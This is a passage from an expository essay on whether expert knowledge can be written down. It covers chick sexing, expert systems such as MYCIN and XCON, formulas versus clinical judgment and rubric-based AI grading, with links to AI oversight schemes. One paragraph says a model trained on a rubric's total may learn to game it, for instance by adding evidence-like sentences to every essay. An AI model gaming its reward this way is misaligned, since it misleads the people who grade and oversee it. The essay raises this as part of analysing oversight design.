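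The psychologist Irving Biederman had studied a published set of 18 pictures of chick genitals on and off for almost twenty years without working out how to tell the sexes apart. For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987), he and Shiffrar asked Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over fifty years, to circle the important area in each picture. Once they knew where to look, they noticed that the male bead bulged outwards and the female bead was flat or curved inwards. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch.

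They put this on a single page, where they explained how to find the bead and said that a male's looks round, like a ball or a watermelon, while a female's looks flat or pointed, like an upside-down pine tree. Then they asked 36 students and faculty members with no experience to sort the 18 pictures, nine of each sex. Half of them spent about a minute reading the page and then sorted the pictures again in a different order. Their accuracy rose from 60.5% to 84%. Accuracy fell from 59% to 54% among people who tried again without the page. Five professionals with an average of 24 years in the job scored 72%.

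The novices also began to make the same mistakes as the professionals. The correlation between the two groups' scores on individual pictures rose from 0.21 before the novices read the page to 0.82 afterwards, so the novices were probably using much the same feature as the professionals.

This doesn't mean anyone can learn the job in a minute. A researcher had chosen the pictures to show rare and difficult cases. None of the professionals had seen such pictures before, and with a live chick they can press on the bead and watch its shape change. When Biederman and Shiffrar weighted the results by how common each type of chick was, the professionals' expected score rose to 84%, although the instructed novices still did better, at 90%. Biederman and Shiffrar had also found their rule in the same 18 pictures they used for the test, so it might work less well on new ones. The two novice groups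 also came from different universities, rather than being assigned at random.

An accuracy of 90% would not have been enough for a hatchery. One hatchery in the 1960s paid sexers a cent for each chick they sexed correctly and charged them 35 cents for each mistake, so someone who was right 90% of the time would have lost an average of 2.6 cents per chick. The professionals said they reached 95% within about two and a half months but needed two to six years to reach their best. They spent much of that time learning rare types, some of which don't fit the simple rule. Biederman and Shiffrar suggested that an album of these types would speed up the learning, but they didn't test one.

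Even so, Polanyi was too pessimistic about words and pictures. A short page conveyed much of what the experts saw, although the expert could not have been expected to write it himself. Carlson knew where to look, and Biederman and Shiffrar, psychologists who studied how people perceive shapes, found a description that a beginner could use. They called this an expert systems approach, after the computer programs built by interviewing experts and writing down their rules.

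### What better questions could bring out

Collins eventually decided that his early studies had mixed together different kinds of tacit knowledge. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he called them *relational*, *somatic* and *collective*.

Relational tacit knowledge could be stated but hasn't been. Someone may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what another person needs to hear. Better questions can bring it out gradually. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a later reply to reviewers, Collins said that much of what the laser builders had learned was of this kind, which makes his most famous example weaker evidence that expertise cannot be put into words. But someone still has to think of the questions. The Glasgow physicists could have asked how long the thread should be if they had known that it mattered, but they found out by watching. A worker who sees only an expert's written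 answers can't discover such details by watching.

Somatic tacit knowledge concerns what people's bodies can do, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collins thought that scientists could in principle make this explicit too, but they would have to study the cyclist rather than question her. She may have no idea how she balances, or be mistaken about it, as people sometimes are about their own reasons. *Tacit knowledge and its antonyms* (2012) objects that Collins blurs the difference between a process and someone's knowledge of it. A physiologist who explains balance describes what happens in the cyclist's body, but may not state anything the cyclist knows. The explanation might help an engineer build a machine that rides a bicycle, even if it would not help a beginner.

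Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by taking part. It includes the rules of a language and the habits that let cyclists ride safely among other traffic. In Collins's example, a machine can do much of a master baker's work, but deciding how much a loaf may vary before it becomes unacceptable depends on what people in that society expect. Questioning people about this knowledge can produce any number of examples without producing a rule. In algebra, for example, *x* means the same thing in chalk as in ink, but a capital *X* sometimes means something else, and a list of every past use would not settle what the next one means. Collins believed that nobody could make this knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", though he allowed that a future scientist might.

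This may be less of a problem for a tree of people than it sounds. Workers from the same society already share its collective knowledge, so they can judge a loaf or a sentence without a rule. But they need to see enough of the case to use that knowledge, and a low-bandwidth overseer might not see enough.

In the harder cases, even the expert doesn't have the answer. One of the laser builders had four contradictory theories of how his own device worked. Another group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run and gave up. Questioning the people who built the original would not have produced an explanation, because they had not discovered it yet. Likewise, the physicists could recognise the right amount of grease for a sapphire crystal only roughly and after many trials. By contrast, the electrode tolerances and the shape of a chick's bead were merely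 unstated, since somebody already knew them or could point to them. The other cases would need more experiments before anyone could write the answers down.

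## What did the builders of expert systems find when they questioned experts?

In 1965, a group at Stanford University began working with chemists to build expert systems, which are programs that apply specialists' rules. The group later worked with doctors, and companies eventually built their own systems. These projects were a long practical test of whether people can write down a specialist's skill in small pieces.

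### Rules that a doctor could read

MYCIN, one of the Stanford programs, advised doctors on blood infections and meningitis. It often had to recommend drugs before a laboratory had identified the organism. Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, printed one of its rules, which in plainer language reads:

- If the sample came from the patient's blood,
- and a standard dye test shows that the organism is gram-negative,
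- and the organism is shaped like a rod,
- and the patient's defences against infection are weak,
- then there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that the organism is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

The 0.6 is the expert's confidence in the rule. MYCIN used *backward chaining*, starting from a possible conclusion and searching for rules that would support it. If the doctor's data didn't settle one of a rule's conditions, the program made that condition a new goal and searched for rules that would establish it. This produced something like a decomposition tree, with a subquestion for each unsettled condition.

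In one consultation, MYCIN asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor typed WHY. A companion program, TEIRESIAS, then displayed the rule that MYCIN was trying to apply. MYCIN had already established that the organism was gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. Under the rule, if the patient had also caught it outside hospital, there was strong evidence (0.8) that it belonged to a family of gut bacteria. The doctor then typed HOW to see how MYCIN had reached its conclusion about oxygen.

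Feigenbaum wanted each rule to hold a "chunk" of knowledge that would mean something to a specialist by itself. Ought later similarly required the pieces of a split task to be meaningful. A doctor could read one of MYCIN's rules and disagree with it, unlike the clerks who run a program they do not understand.

The rules were less independent than the builders had hoped. In the chapter *Knowledge Engineering*, MYCIN's developers admit that they had expected experts to write new rules without looking at the existing ones. But some experts found it hard to choose a confidence number until they had compared the new rule with similar ones. The developers had also expected that experts could ignore how the program combined its rules, but an expert sometimes had to know how a new rule would affect the whole diagnosis.

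### Getting the rules out of the expert

Feigenbaum called the person who questioned the expert and wrote the rules a *knowledge engineer*. He thought experts kept much of their knowledge private because they were unable to share it, since an expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing". This is close to Polanyi's claim about tacit knowledge, but Feigenbaum was more hopeful. He believed an outsider could uncover the private knowledge by patiently working through many specific problems with the expert.

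The work usually began with interviews, in which the engineer learned the field's vocabulary. *Knowledge Engineering* describes this as the hardest stage, because the expert needed help to organise what she knew, and the words she would use with a novice were probably inadequate for solving difficult problems. Once the engineer and expert had a framework, they could add rules quickly. The engineer then ran the system on old cases to check that the new rules had not broken anything, and the expert tried it on new cases until she found a mistake. They repeated this until a substantial number of new cases produced no problems. The program TEIRESIAS could help by leading an expert who disagreed with a diagnosis back to the faulty step in the reasoning, although MYCIN's specialists never used the whole program routinely.

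The method could work very quickly. PUFF, a program that interpreted lung tests at the Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco, contained 55 rules that no medical textbook recorded. The engineers extracted them from a lung specialist using 100 carefully chosen cases. The gaps and contradictions that emerged sometimes surprised or frustrated him. The project took him less than 50 hours and the engineers less than 20 person-weeks, partly because they reused MYCIN's software with the infection rules removed. On 150 new cases, PUFF agreed with expert diagnoses about 90% to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and how close a match was required. This measures how well the program copied expert opinion, which could itself have been wrong.

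Most projects were slower, and Feigenbaum called acquiring this knowledge "the bottleneck problem" in building useful systems. A program could gain knowledge only as fast as an engineer and an expert could agree on it, and people came to call this limit the *knowledge acquisition bottleneck*.

Experts could also write rules together. *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems* describes an informal experiment in which 18 general practitioners spent a weekend recording how they diagnosed four routine but not trivial conditions. They concluded that they could agree on draft rules once they concentrated on making them explicit enough for a program. But doctors with similar training may all leave out the same thing, so their agreement doesn't show that the rules were complete.

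*First generation expert systems* (1988), a review of interviewing methods, found that builders often put too much trust in textbooks and in experts' accounts of how they solved problems. It concluded that no method was always best and that builders should choose one to suit the task and the expert. Psychologists later developed similar methods, called *cognitive task analysis*, which use structured interviews and observation to find the decisions that experts leave out when they describe their work.

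### MYCIN against the specialists

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) provides the strongest evidence that written rules could match medical experts. A doctor who did not know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult meningitis cases from hospital records and wrote a detailed summary of each. MYCIN, seven Stanford doctors and a medical student each recommended treatment based on these summaries. Including the treatment the patient had actually received, there were ten prescriptions for each case.

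Eight specialists from other institutions then judged the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a computer program. They counted a prescription as acceptable if it matched their own or was a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases in which most judges accepted the treatment | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism |
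|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 57.5% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 60% | 5 of 10 | 1 |
| Five faculty specialists, on average | 55.5% | 4.4 of 10 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 of 10 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 of 10 | 3 |

MYCIN did at least as well as the specialists, but it beat the best of them by only two ratings out of 80. The judges also disagreed with each other, which lowered everyone's scores. In one case, MYCIN and four of the judges prescribed penicillin, while the other four wanted a second drug as well and marked MYCIN's choice unacceptable.

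One advantage of MYCIN was that it always considered rare diseases. Five of the seven prescriptions that missed a treatable organism were for the patient with tuberculous meningitis. A subtle clue in that case was a week of headaches and other neurological symptoms before admission. MYCIN's rules drew on several specialists, published case reports and hundreds of medical records, so no single expert had to state everything the program used.

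With only ten cases, the result is imprecise. The test also left out examining the patient and deciding which findings to record, because everyone worked from the same written summary. A doctor who can sense that a patient is seriously ill before she can say why would have had no chance to use that ability.

### What the first account left out

Customers of Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer, could choose from about 400 components for one of its machines, and most orders were unique. Someone had to check that each order was complete and work out how the parts would fit together. The company had tried several times to automate this with ordinary programs and failed. In December 1978, John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University began work on a rule-based program, which he called R1 and Digital called XCON.

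An engineer at Digital had already divided the job into subtasks. McDermott explains in *The Formative Years* that these depended on each other only loosely and could be done in order. A typical configuration took about 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible paths at each, but a program with enough knowledge could always choose correctly and never had to undo its work. XCON is therefore good evidence about a task that splits well, but weaker evidence about work in which a late discovery can overturn an early decision.

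McDermott wrote the first version of the program from the engineer's explanations and two manuals. It had about 250 rules and could configure simple orders, and he guessed that it contained half the knowledge it needed. He showed its output to experts and asked them about each mistake. Fixing one problem usually uncovered several related rules that nobody had mentioned. By September 1979 the program had about 750 rules. The additional 500 or so covered special situations, which had therefore required twice as many rules as the basic task.

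Two thirds of the rules were missing from the first version of the program. This is only a rough measure of what the experts had left out, because the first version was a demonstration and some of the later rules were redundant. When McDermott's team rewrote the program the next year, they needed only about 500 rules. Still, McDermott concluded that the experts could apparently supply the missing knowledge only when a mistake showed them what it was. They had wrongly sworn that they had told him everything about two of the subtasks.

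Digital then tested the program on 50 recent orders. A team of six experts spent eight hours checking the first order, two hours on the second and about an hour on each of the rest. They found 12 mistakes, ten of them at a finer level of detail than human configurers normally worked out. Many people expected XCON would soon configure at least 90% of orders correctly.

Between May and December 1980, however, staff filed problem reports on about 40% of the orders. The reports fell fairly evenly into five groups: wrong rules, missing rules, errors in the component database, errors in the data that people entered, and complaints about configurations that were actually correct. Faulty configuration knowledge, which covers the first two groups, therefore probably affected roughly 16% of orders. McDermott later described the program as "a very inexperienced configurer" at the end of the 50-order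 test, because it had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

The experts had also not thought to explain how people would use the results. XCON automatically added any parts missing from an order, which was one of the main reasons for building it. In July 1980 a manager complained that this made the program less useful. When an order was incomplete, his plant assembled what it could and asked the customer about the rest, so it needed a diagram without the extra parts. McDermott's team had to modify the program to configure such orders twice.

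XCON eventually became very successful. *Configuration with R1/XCon* reports that it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95–98% accuracy, and that it saved Digital an estimated $25 million a year.

### The rules kept changing

By 1987, XCON had grown to 6,200 rules. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen report in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987) that about half of them changed every year. Experts' poor memories were one reason, but Digital also kept introducing new components, so even an expert who could state everything she knew would have had to keep updating her account.

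Polit, a Digital employee, writes in *R1 And Beyond* that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. Digital's engineers needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could take over XCON. The company later gave the people who would maintain its systems a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Writing down other people's expertise was evidently a skill that people had to learn partly by working alongside those who already had that skill.

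Adding rules one at a time also made the whole program harder to understand. McDermott found that this approach was necessary but made the rules convoluted, with many special rules where one general rule would do. Soloway and colleagues report that the later program performed satisfactorily but became harder and harder to change. An engineer could read any single rule without being able to predict the effect of changing it.

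Expert systems were also *brittle*, meaning they could fail badly on cases their rules didn't cover. DENDRAL, the Stanford group's program for working out the structure of molecules from instrument data, rivalled human experts only on the few families of molecules for which chemists had given it specialist knowledge. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, explain that programs built from experts' rules mostly relied on ready-made tactics rather than first principles. Such programs have little to fall back on when no tactic fits. Research systems that reasoned in smaller steps were usually too slow for large practical problems because each step achieved so little.

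Businesses mostly chose simpler software, preferring databases (tables of facts) because they were far easier to build and maintain. *Knowledge Acquisition*, a page on the computer scientist Tom Gruber's website, attributes this to the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

### Finding rules without asking

Because experts leave out so much, one alternative is to collect examples of their work and have a computer look for the rules. The Stanford group tried this with META-DENDRAL. A mass spectrometer breaks molecules into pieces and records the weights of the pieces. Chemists then work out what the original molecule was, using rules about which bonds are likely to break. META-DENDRAL started with molecules of known structure. It listed the breaks that could explain each measurement, searched for general rules that fitted many of them, and then removed or refined rules that conflicted with the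 evidence.

In some tests the program recreated rules that the group had previously obtained from experts. It also found rules for a family of ringed molecules that chemists did not yet fully understand. Experts judged these rules excellent, and a chemistry journal published them. The group could not have got these rules from interviews, because nobody knew them yet, but they could still be written in a form chemists understood.

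In 1980, Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky compared two ways of producing rules for diagnosing soybean diseases. They wrote one set from what a plant disease expert told them, and a program derived the other from plants with known diagnoses. Both sets linked symptoms and growing conditions to diseases, so an expert could read and correct either one. When the researchers tested both sets on further cases, the program's rules were more accurate.

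This suggests that the expert knew how to diagnose more plants than his own rules could. But the comparison used one crop, and a different expert or a longer series of corrections might have produced better rules. It would also be hard to repeat exactly. *Soybean Disease Diagnosis* (1992), a researcher's note passed on by email, describes how two later copies of the data differed from the 1980 paper.

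For these tasks, then, it is more plausible that experts are bad at stating what they know than that their knowledge cannot be stated. PUFF's rules were unpublished until someone asked experts the right questions, and the soybean program found useful rules without questioning experts. But in all these projects, people first had to turn the case into a list of features, for example by describing the spots on a leaf or deciding whether a patient's cough was mild or severe. The rules were applied only after this step, so their success doesn't show that anyone could have written down how to do the step itself.

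The most productive way of questioning experts also depended on their ability to recognise mistakes. XCON's experts could not list every rule in advance, but given an hour they could find what was wrong with a finished configuration. A tree of workers could improve its instructions in the same way if someone can judge its finished answers. Amplification and debate are meant for problems where nobody can do that reliably, so an omitted rule might never be noticed.

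## Is a judgment built from parts worse than a judgment of the whole?

When MYCIN gave advice, a doctor first described the patient and the program then combined the details into a diagnosis. Psychologists treat collecting information about a case and combining it into a verdict as separate jobs, and they have run well over a hundred comparisons of ways to do the second. Most of this evidence favours judging a case part by part and combining the parts by a fixed rule, at least when somebody can later measure the outcome.

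A fixed rule of this kind is called *mechanical combination*. For example, midwives calculate a newborn's Apgar score by rating heart rate, breathing, reflexes, muscle tone and colour as 0, 1 or 2 and adding the five numbers. In *clinical combination*, someone considers all the information and forms an overall judgment without following a stated rule. The term isn't limited to medicine, so an admissions committee that discusses each applicant's file until it agrees on a decision is also combining clinically. Either method can use any kind of information. A psychologist may form an impression from test scores, and a formula may include a nurse's note that a patient seems withdrawn.

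### Formulas against experts

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 prisoners whom Illinois had released on parole. He predicted how each would do by counting how many of 21 factors, such as the type of crime and the number of previous offences, were in the prisoner's favour. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, report that the psychiatrists were slightly better at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail. The psychiatrists also left many cases undecided, while the count gave a prediction for every prisoner.

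Experts can have more information than a formula and still predict no better. In 1943 Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors' predictions of students' college grades with those of a formula that used only an aptitude test and school grades. The counsellors had these too, plus several other tests, an eight-page form about the student's life and an interview. They were about as accurate as the formula for women and less accurate for men.

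The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 such studies in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He counted one as a win for the experts, but a later correction made it a tie, so the formulas did at least as well in every study. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled a much larger set of studies on health and human behaviour and found that mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average.

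That set contained 136 studies. Grove and Meehl counted a study as favouring one side if that side's advantage was at least as large as the difference between getting 50% and 60% of cases right. By this standard, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were roughly even and eight favoured the experts. The experts always had at least as much information as the formula, and in most studies they had more. Their training and experience made little difference. The eight studies that favoured the experts had nothing obvious in common, and Grove and Meehl attributed them to chance and the experts' extra information.

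In almost half of the studies, neither formulas nor experts did clearly better, so it is too strong to say, as people sometimes do, that this research shows formulas beat experts. But a formula that only matches an expert may still be the better choice, because it is usually cheaper and anyone can inspect it.

The gap seems larger in hiring. In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013), Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues pooled 25 samples from 17 studies of workers and students. They measured accuracy as the correlation between predictions and outcomes, where 0 means the predictions are useless and 1 means they are perfect.

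| What the predictions were about | Samples | Formula | Formula, strictest correction | Expert judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Career advancement | 5 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Students' average grades | 6 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 3 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

A formula partly fits accidents of the group that researchers used to build it, so it will do worse on the next group. The strictest correction allows for this, and it removes the formula's advantage for career advancement and for academic results other than grades. Before any correction, the formula was ahead in 24 of the 25 samples. The exception was a study of 38 graduate students, in which faculty ratings correlated at 0.74 with later results and the formula at 0.54.

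Experts' overall judgments still have some value. *A meta-analysis of the relationship between individual assessments and job performance* (2015) pooled 39 studies in which assessors combined several kinds of evidence into one evaluation of a candidate, and found that their recommendations were useful predictors of job performance.

### Why a model of a judge can beat the judge

A formula can beat an expert even when researchers have fitted it only to her own judgments rather than to the right answers. They record her verdicts on many cases, find the weighted sum of the facts that comes closest to reproducing those verdicts, and use that sum in her place. This method is known as *bootstrapping*.

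Lewis Goldberg tried this in 1970 with 29 clinical psychologists who had used a personality test to judge whether patients were neurotic or psychotic. Robyn Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), reports that 26 of the 29 models were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated. Dawes thought the models did better because a model keeps the judge's underlying policy and removes everything else that affects her. She may, for instance, give more weight to an interview on one day than on another, or mark a candidate down because the previous one was excellent.

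The *lens model*, which comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, makes this explanation precise. A judge cannot see the outcome she wants to predict, so she looks at it through a set of *cues*, such as test scores and interview ratings. The accuracy of her judgments is then

$$r_a = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *rₐ* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the outcomes.
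- *Rₑ* is the environment's predictability, or how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the outcomes.
- *Rₛ* is the judge's consistency, or how well a weighted sum of the cues reproduces her verdicts.
- *G* measures how closely the predictions from her weights match those from the best weights.
- *C* is her unmodelled skill. It is high if she departs from her usual weights in the cases where the outcome also departs from the best formula.

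Suppose that *Rₑ* and *Rₛ* are both 0.8, that her weights are perfect, so *G* = 1, and that she has no unmodelled skill, so *C* = 0. Her accuracy is then

$$r_a = 1 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$$

A model of this judge uses her weights but applies them with perfect consistency, so its accuracy is *G* × *Rₑ* = 0.8. The judge lost a fifth of the possible accuracy by applying the same weights inconsistently.

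Unmodelled skill could make up for this. In the example, the second half of the equation is *C* × 0.6 × 0.6, so the judge would match her model if *C* reached about 0.44. Kuncel and colleagues, citing a 2008 meta-analysis of lens model studies by Natalia Karelaia and Robin Hogarth, report that *C* is typically zero or very small. When judges depart from their usual weights for a particular case, they therefore mostly add error.

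Dawes knew of one published exception to the success of bootstrapping. Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers got 74% right on average, and the models of them got 72%. But Goldberg reanalysed the data after rescaling some very unevenly distributed financial ratios, and 72% of the models then beat the officers they were based on. Whether the model or the person is more accurate can evidently depend on how the data are prepared.

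Asking more people can also make judgments more consistent. Suppose four judges all use the weights in the example and their inconsistencies are unrelated. Averaging their verdicts cuts the random variance to a quarter, which raises *Rₛ* from 0.8 to about 0.94 and accuracy from 0.64 to about 0.75. Kuncel and colleagues thought averaging across several raters was the most promising way to improve expert judgment. A decomposition tree could easily do this by giving the same question to several workers, although copies of one person would probably make many of the same errors.

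### Equal weights

A *proper linear model* is a weighted sum of cues, with the weights chosen to predict the outcome as well as possible. Dawes called a linear model *improper* if its weights were set some other way, such as by a judge's intuition or by weighting every cue equally.

Dawes tested a proper model and an equal-weights model on 111 psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon. The models used an entrance exam score, earlier grades and the selectivity of the student's previous college to predict how highly the faculty rated the student some years later. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the faculty's later ratings, although Dawes could use only 23 of the students for this figure. The correlation was 0.38 for the proper model, tested on students not used to set its weights, and 0.48 for the equal-weights model.

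Equal weights do well partly because the exact weights matter less than people expect. Take two unrelated cues on the same scale, and suppose that the first deserves twice the weight of the second. The correlation between the best sum and an equally weighted one is

$$G = \frac{2 + 1}{\sqrt{2^2 + 1^2}\,\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2}} = \frac{3}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 0.95$$

If predictability is 0.8, the equal weights would have an accuracy of about 0.76, still well above the inconsistent judge's 0.64. Researchers need about 15 or 20 cases for each cue before fitted weights do better than equal ones on new cases. However, the best results in Grove and Meehl's review came from weighted formulas.

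Dawes also described a formula that predicts how happy a couple is from only two cues. It subtracts how often they argue from how often they have sex. Among 42 couples who had kept a record of both, all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex, but only two of the 30 happy couples did. No expert had to weigh the cues, but somebody had to think of them and know that one was a good sign and the other a bad one.

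### Cues that only an expert can see

Dawes concluded that people are much better at selecting and coding information than at integrating it. He illustrated this with a study by Hillel Einhorn, in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom had since died. The doctors coded several features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. These ratings had practically no correlation with how long the patients had lived, but a weighted sum of the features the doctors had coded did predict survival.

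A formula can include what only a trained eye can notice, as long as the expert records each impression. This answers the common objection that formulas leave such impressions out. In 1941 Phyllis Wittman built a scale for predicting how well adults with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. It used 30 ratings by psychiatric staff, some of them extremely interpretive, such as whether the patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. Grove and Meehl's figures imply that the scale put about 81% of 343 patients in the right category, while the psychiatrists' own predictions were right for about 45%. The staff who judged the results of treatment may have known the psychiatrists' predictions, but this would have biased the comparison in the psychiatrists' favor.

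This evidence justifies less splitting for factored cognition than it might seem to. Einhorn's doctors looked at whole biopsies and needed years of training to code even one feature. A formula replaced only the last step, in which they combined several ratings into one. A worker who sees six pixels of a biopsy at a time could not supply those ratings. The doctors also coded all the features of a biopsy themselves, so their view of one feature may have influenced how they coded another. Workers who each rate a single feature in isolation might do worse.

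### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the best-known objection to relying on formulas. Suppose a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema this evening because he nearly always goes on this day of the week. Someone who knows that the man has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. Broken legs are too rare for anyone to have included them in the formula, and countless other rare facts would matter just as much.

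But experts also overrule formulas when they know of no exceptional fact, such as a broken leg, that the formula missed. If a formula gets 80 out of 100 yes-or-no predictions right and an expert reverses ten of them roughly at random, she will spoil about eight correct predictions and fix about two wrong ones, leaving about 74 correct. She improves the total only if the formula was wrong in more than half of the cases she reversed.

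In most of the studies that Grove and Meehl reviewed, the experts had information that the formula lacked, so they had a chance to notice broken legs, but they seldom gained from it. This is good evidence about ordinary cases but weaker evidence about rare ones, because an expert who spots one decisive fact in every thousand cases will hardly change an average over a few hundred. Someone supervising an AI system may care mainly about the rare case, such as the one report in a thousand that conceals a serious danger.

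As a compromise, Kuncel and colleagues suggested letting experts adjust the formula's answer within limits. They also recommended that experts write down their reason for each adjustment, which lets someone check later whether the adjustments helped. The written reason would also give another worker in a tree of subtasks something specific to examine, which an overall impression would not.

### Parts that depend on each other

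Dawes expected weighted sums to work when a higher value on each cue points in the same direction regardless of the other cues. A higher exam score, for instance, is a good sign in almost any applicant. When the meaning of one cue depends on another, a weighted sum can fail completely.

Suppose two witnesses each say whether a car was red or blue, with either answer equally likely from each, and we want to know whether their statements agree. Neither statement alone gives any clue, so every weighted sum of the two has zero correlation with whether they agree. Yet anyone who hears both witnesses can answer immediately. The consistency of a novel's plot depends on many relations like this.

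A designer can fix the formula by adding agreement between the witnesses as a third cue, if she thinks of it. In the studies psychologists have collected, such additions made little difference. Grove and Meehl found that formulas in which one factor could change the effect of another had an advantage of only about two percentage points, after excluding one unusually large study. But most cues may work independently when predicting grades and parole violations, so this result isn't good evidence that adding up scores works for judging a plot or a legal argument.

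### Outcomes that are hard to measure

To compare a formula with an expert, researchers need an outcome to measure both against. They usually choose something an institution already records, such as grades or a supervisor's rating. The expert may have had a different goal. An admissions committee might turn down a strong applicant because nobody in the department could supervise her research, but this would count as a mistake in a study that uses grades as its outcome.

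The outcome being predicted can also be a holistic judgment. Dawes measured the Oregon students' success by the faculty's overall impressions of them, arguing that such impressions largely determine what job a student gets after leaving. Even so, the formula was better at predicting the same kind of judgment it was supposed to improve on.

Dawes accepted that a department would like to predict something like "professional self-actualization", which nobody can define precisely and which might take 20 years or more to appear. He suggested adding up exam scores, grades and letters of recommendation anyway, because each of them probably correlates positively with it. This is a sensible guess, but the evidence for it comes from tasks where people could measure the outcome, which is rarely possible for the questions that amplification and debate are meant to answer.

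### Splitting a numerical estimate

The parts of a judgment may also be quantities that someone multiplies together. A worker estimating how many trips people will make on a new bus route each year could guess the number directly, or she could estimate how many people live near the route, what share of them will use it and how many trips each user will make a year, then multiply the three.

Whether this helps depends on the size of the errors. If the errors in the three parts are unrelated and *s₁*, *s₂* and *s₃* are their typical sizes on a logarithmic scale, the typical error in the product is

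$$s = \sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2 + s_3^2}$$

If each of the three parts is typically wrong by a factor of 2, their product is typically wrong by a factor of 2^√3, or about 3.3. This is much better than a direct guess at a large, unfamiliar number, which could easily be wrong by a factor of 10. But a planner who has worked on many similar routes may be able to guess the total to within a factor of 1.5, and splitting it into parts she knows less well would make her estimate worse.

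The calculation also assumes that some errors will cancel out. If the worker is optimistic about the whole project, she may overestimate all three parts by a factor of 2, making her answer eight times too high. Giving each part to a different worker who doesn't know what the estimate is for could prevent this. Here, limited context might make an answer more accurate as well as easier to check.

### Rubrics for AI graders

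Developers who use a language model to grade another model's work choose between the same two methods. The grader can give an essay a single score out of ten. Or it can answer a list of questions, known as a *rubric*, such as "Does the essay give evidence for its main claim?", and a program can add up the answers.

Under the lens model, a rubric should be more consistent because its weights stay the same from one essay to the next. People can also check its answers one at a time, which they can't do with a single score. But a rubric can miss a decisive fact, as in the broken-leg case. If an essay's most important quotation is invented and no question in the rubric covers quotations, the essay may get full marks. A grader that gives an overall score at least has a chance to account for the invention.

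Omissions from a rubric matter more when developers train a model on the rubric's total score. The students in Dawes's study had not tailored their records to his formula, but a model trained this way will tend to learn whatever earns points. It may, for example, learn to put a sentence that looks like evidence in every essay. A model can exploit a single overall score in the same way, but people would find it harder to work out what had gone wrong.

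To find out whether a rubric's parts are responsible for better grades, a developer would need to compare the rubric with the average of several overall scores from the same grader. A single overall score is too weak a comparison, because averaging four inconsistent judges in the lens model example recovered most of the lost accuracy without splitting the judgment.

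## When is an expert's intuition reliable?

Experts seldom beat formulas at predicting who will do well at college or break parole. Yet a chess master can find a strong move within seconds, and an experienced fire officer can sense that a building is about to collapse. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to explain this difference. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgments go wrong, while Klein had studied professionals who make them well. They expected to disagree about many things, but in 2009 they published a joint account of when intuition deserves trust, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*.

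Both accepted Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". Something in the situation reminds the expert of information in her memory, and that information gives her the answer. On this view, a nurse who senses that a baby is gravely ill does much the same thing as someone who can tell from a friend's voice on the phone that the friend is tired.

### What a chess master remembers

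Simon studied recognition in chess players. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot had already found that masters consider better moves than weaker players do, but not more of them. Masters could also rebuild a position almost perfectly after looking at it for five seconds.

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated this memory test with a master, a good amateur and a beginner. Some of the positions came from the middle of real games and had 24 to 26 pieces on the board. For others, Chase and Simon moved the pieces to random squares. The players placed roughly this many pieces correctly after a single look:

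| Position | Master | Good amateur | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a real game | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Random | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |

The master evidently didn't have a better memory for everything. Chase and Simon thought he saw the board as *chunks*, groups of pieces he had met many times before. Someone who can keep only about five things in mind can remember more than 20 pieces if each thing is a group of four or five. Chase and Simon estimated that a master learns 50,000 to 100,000 such patterns, which takes about ten years of serious play.

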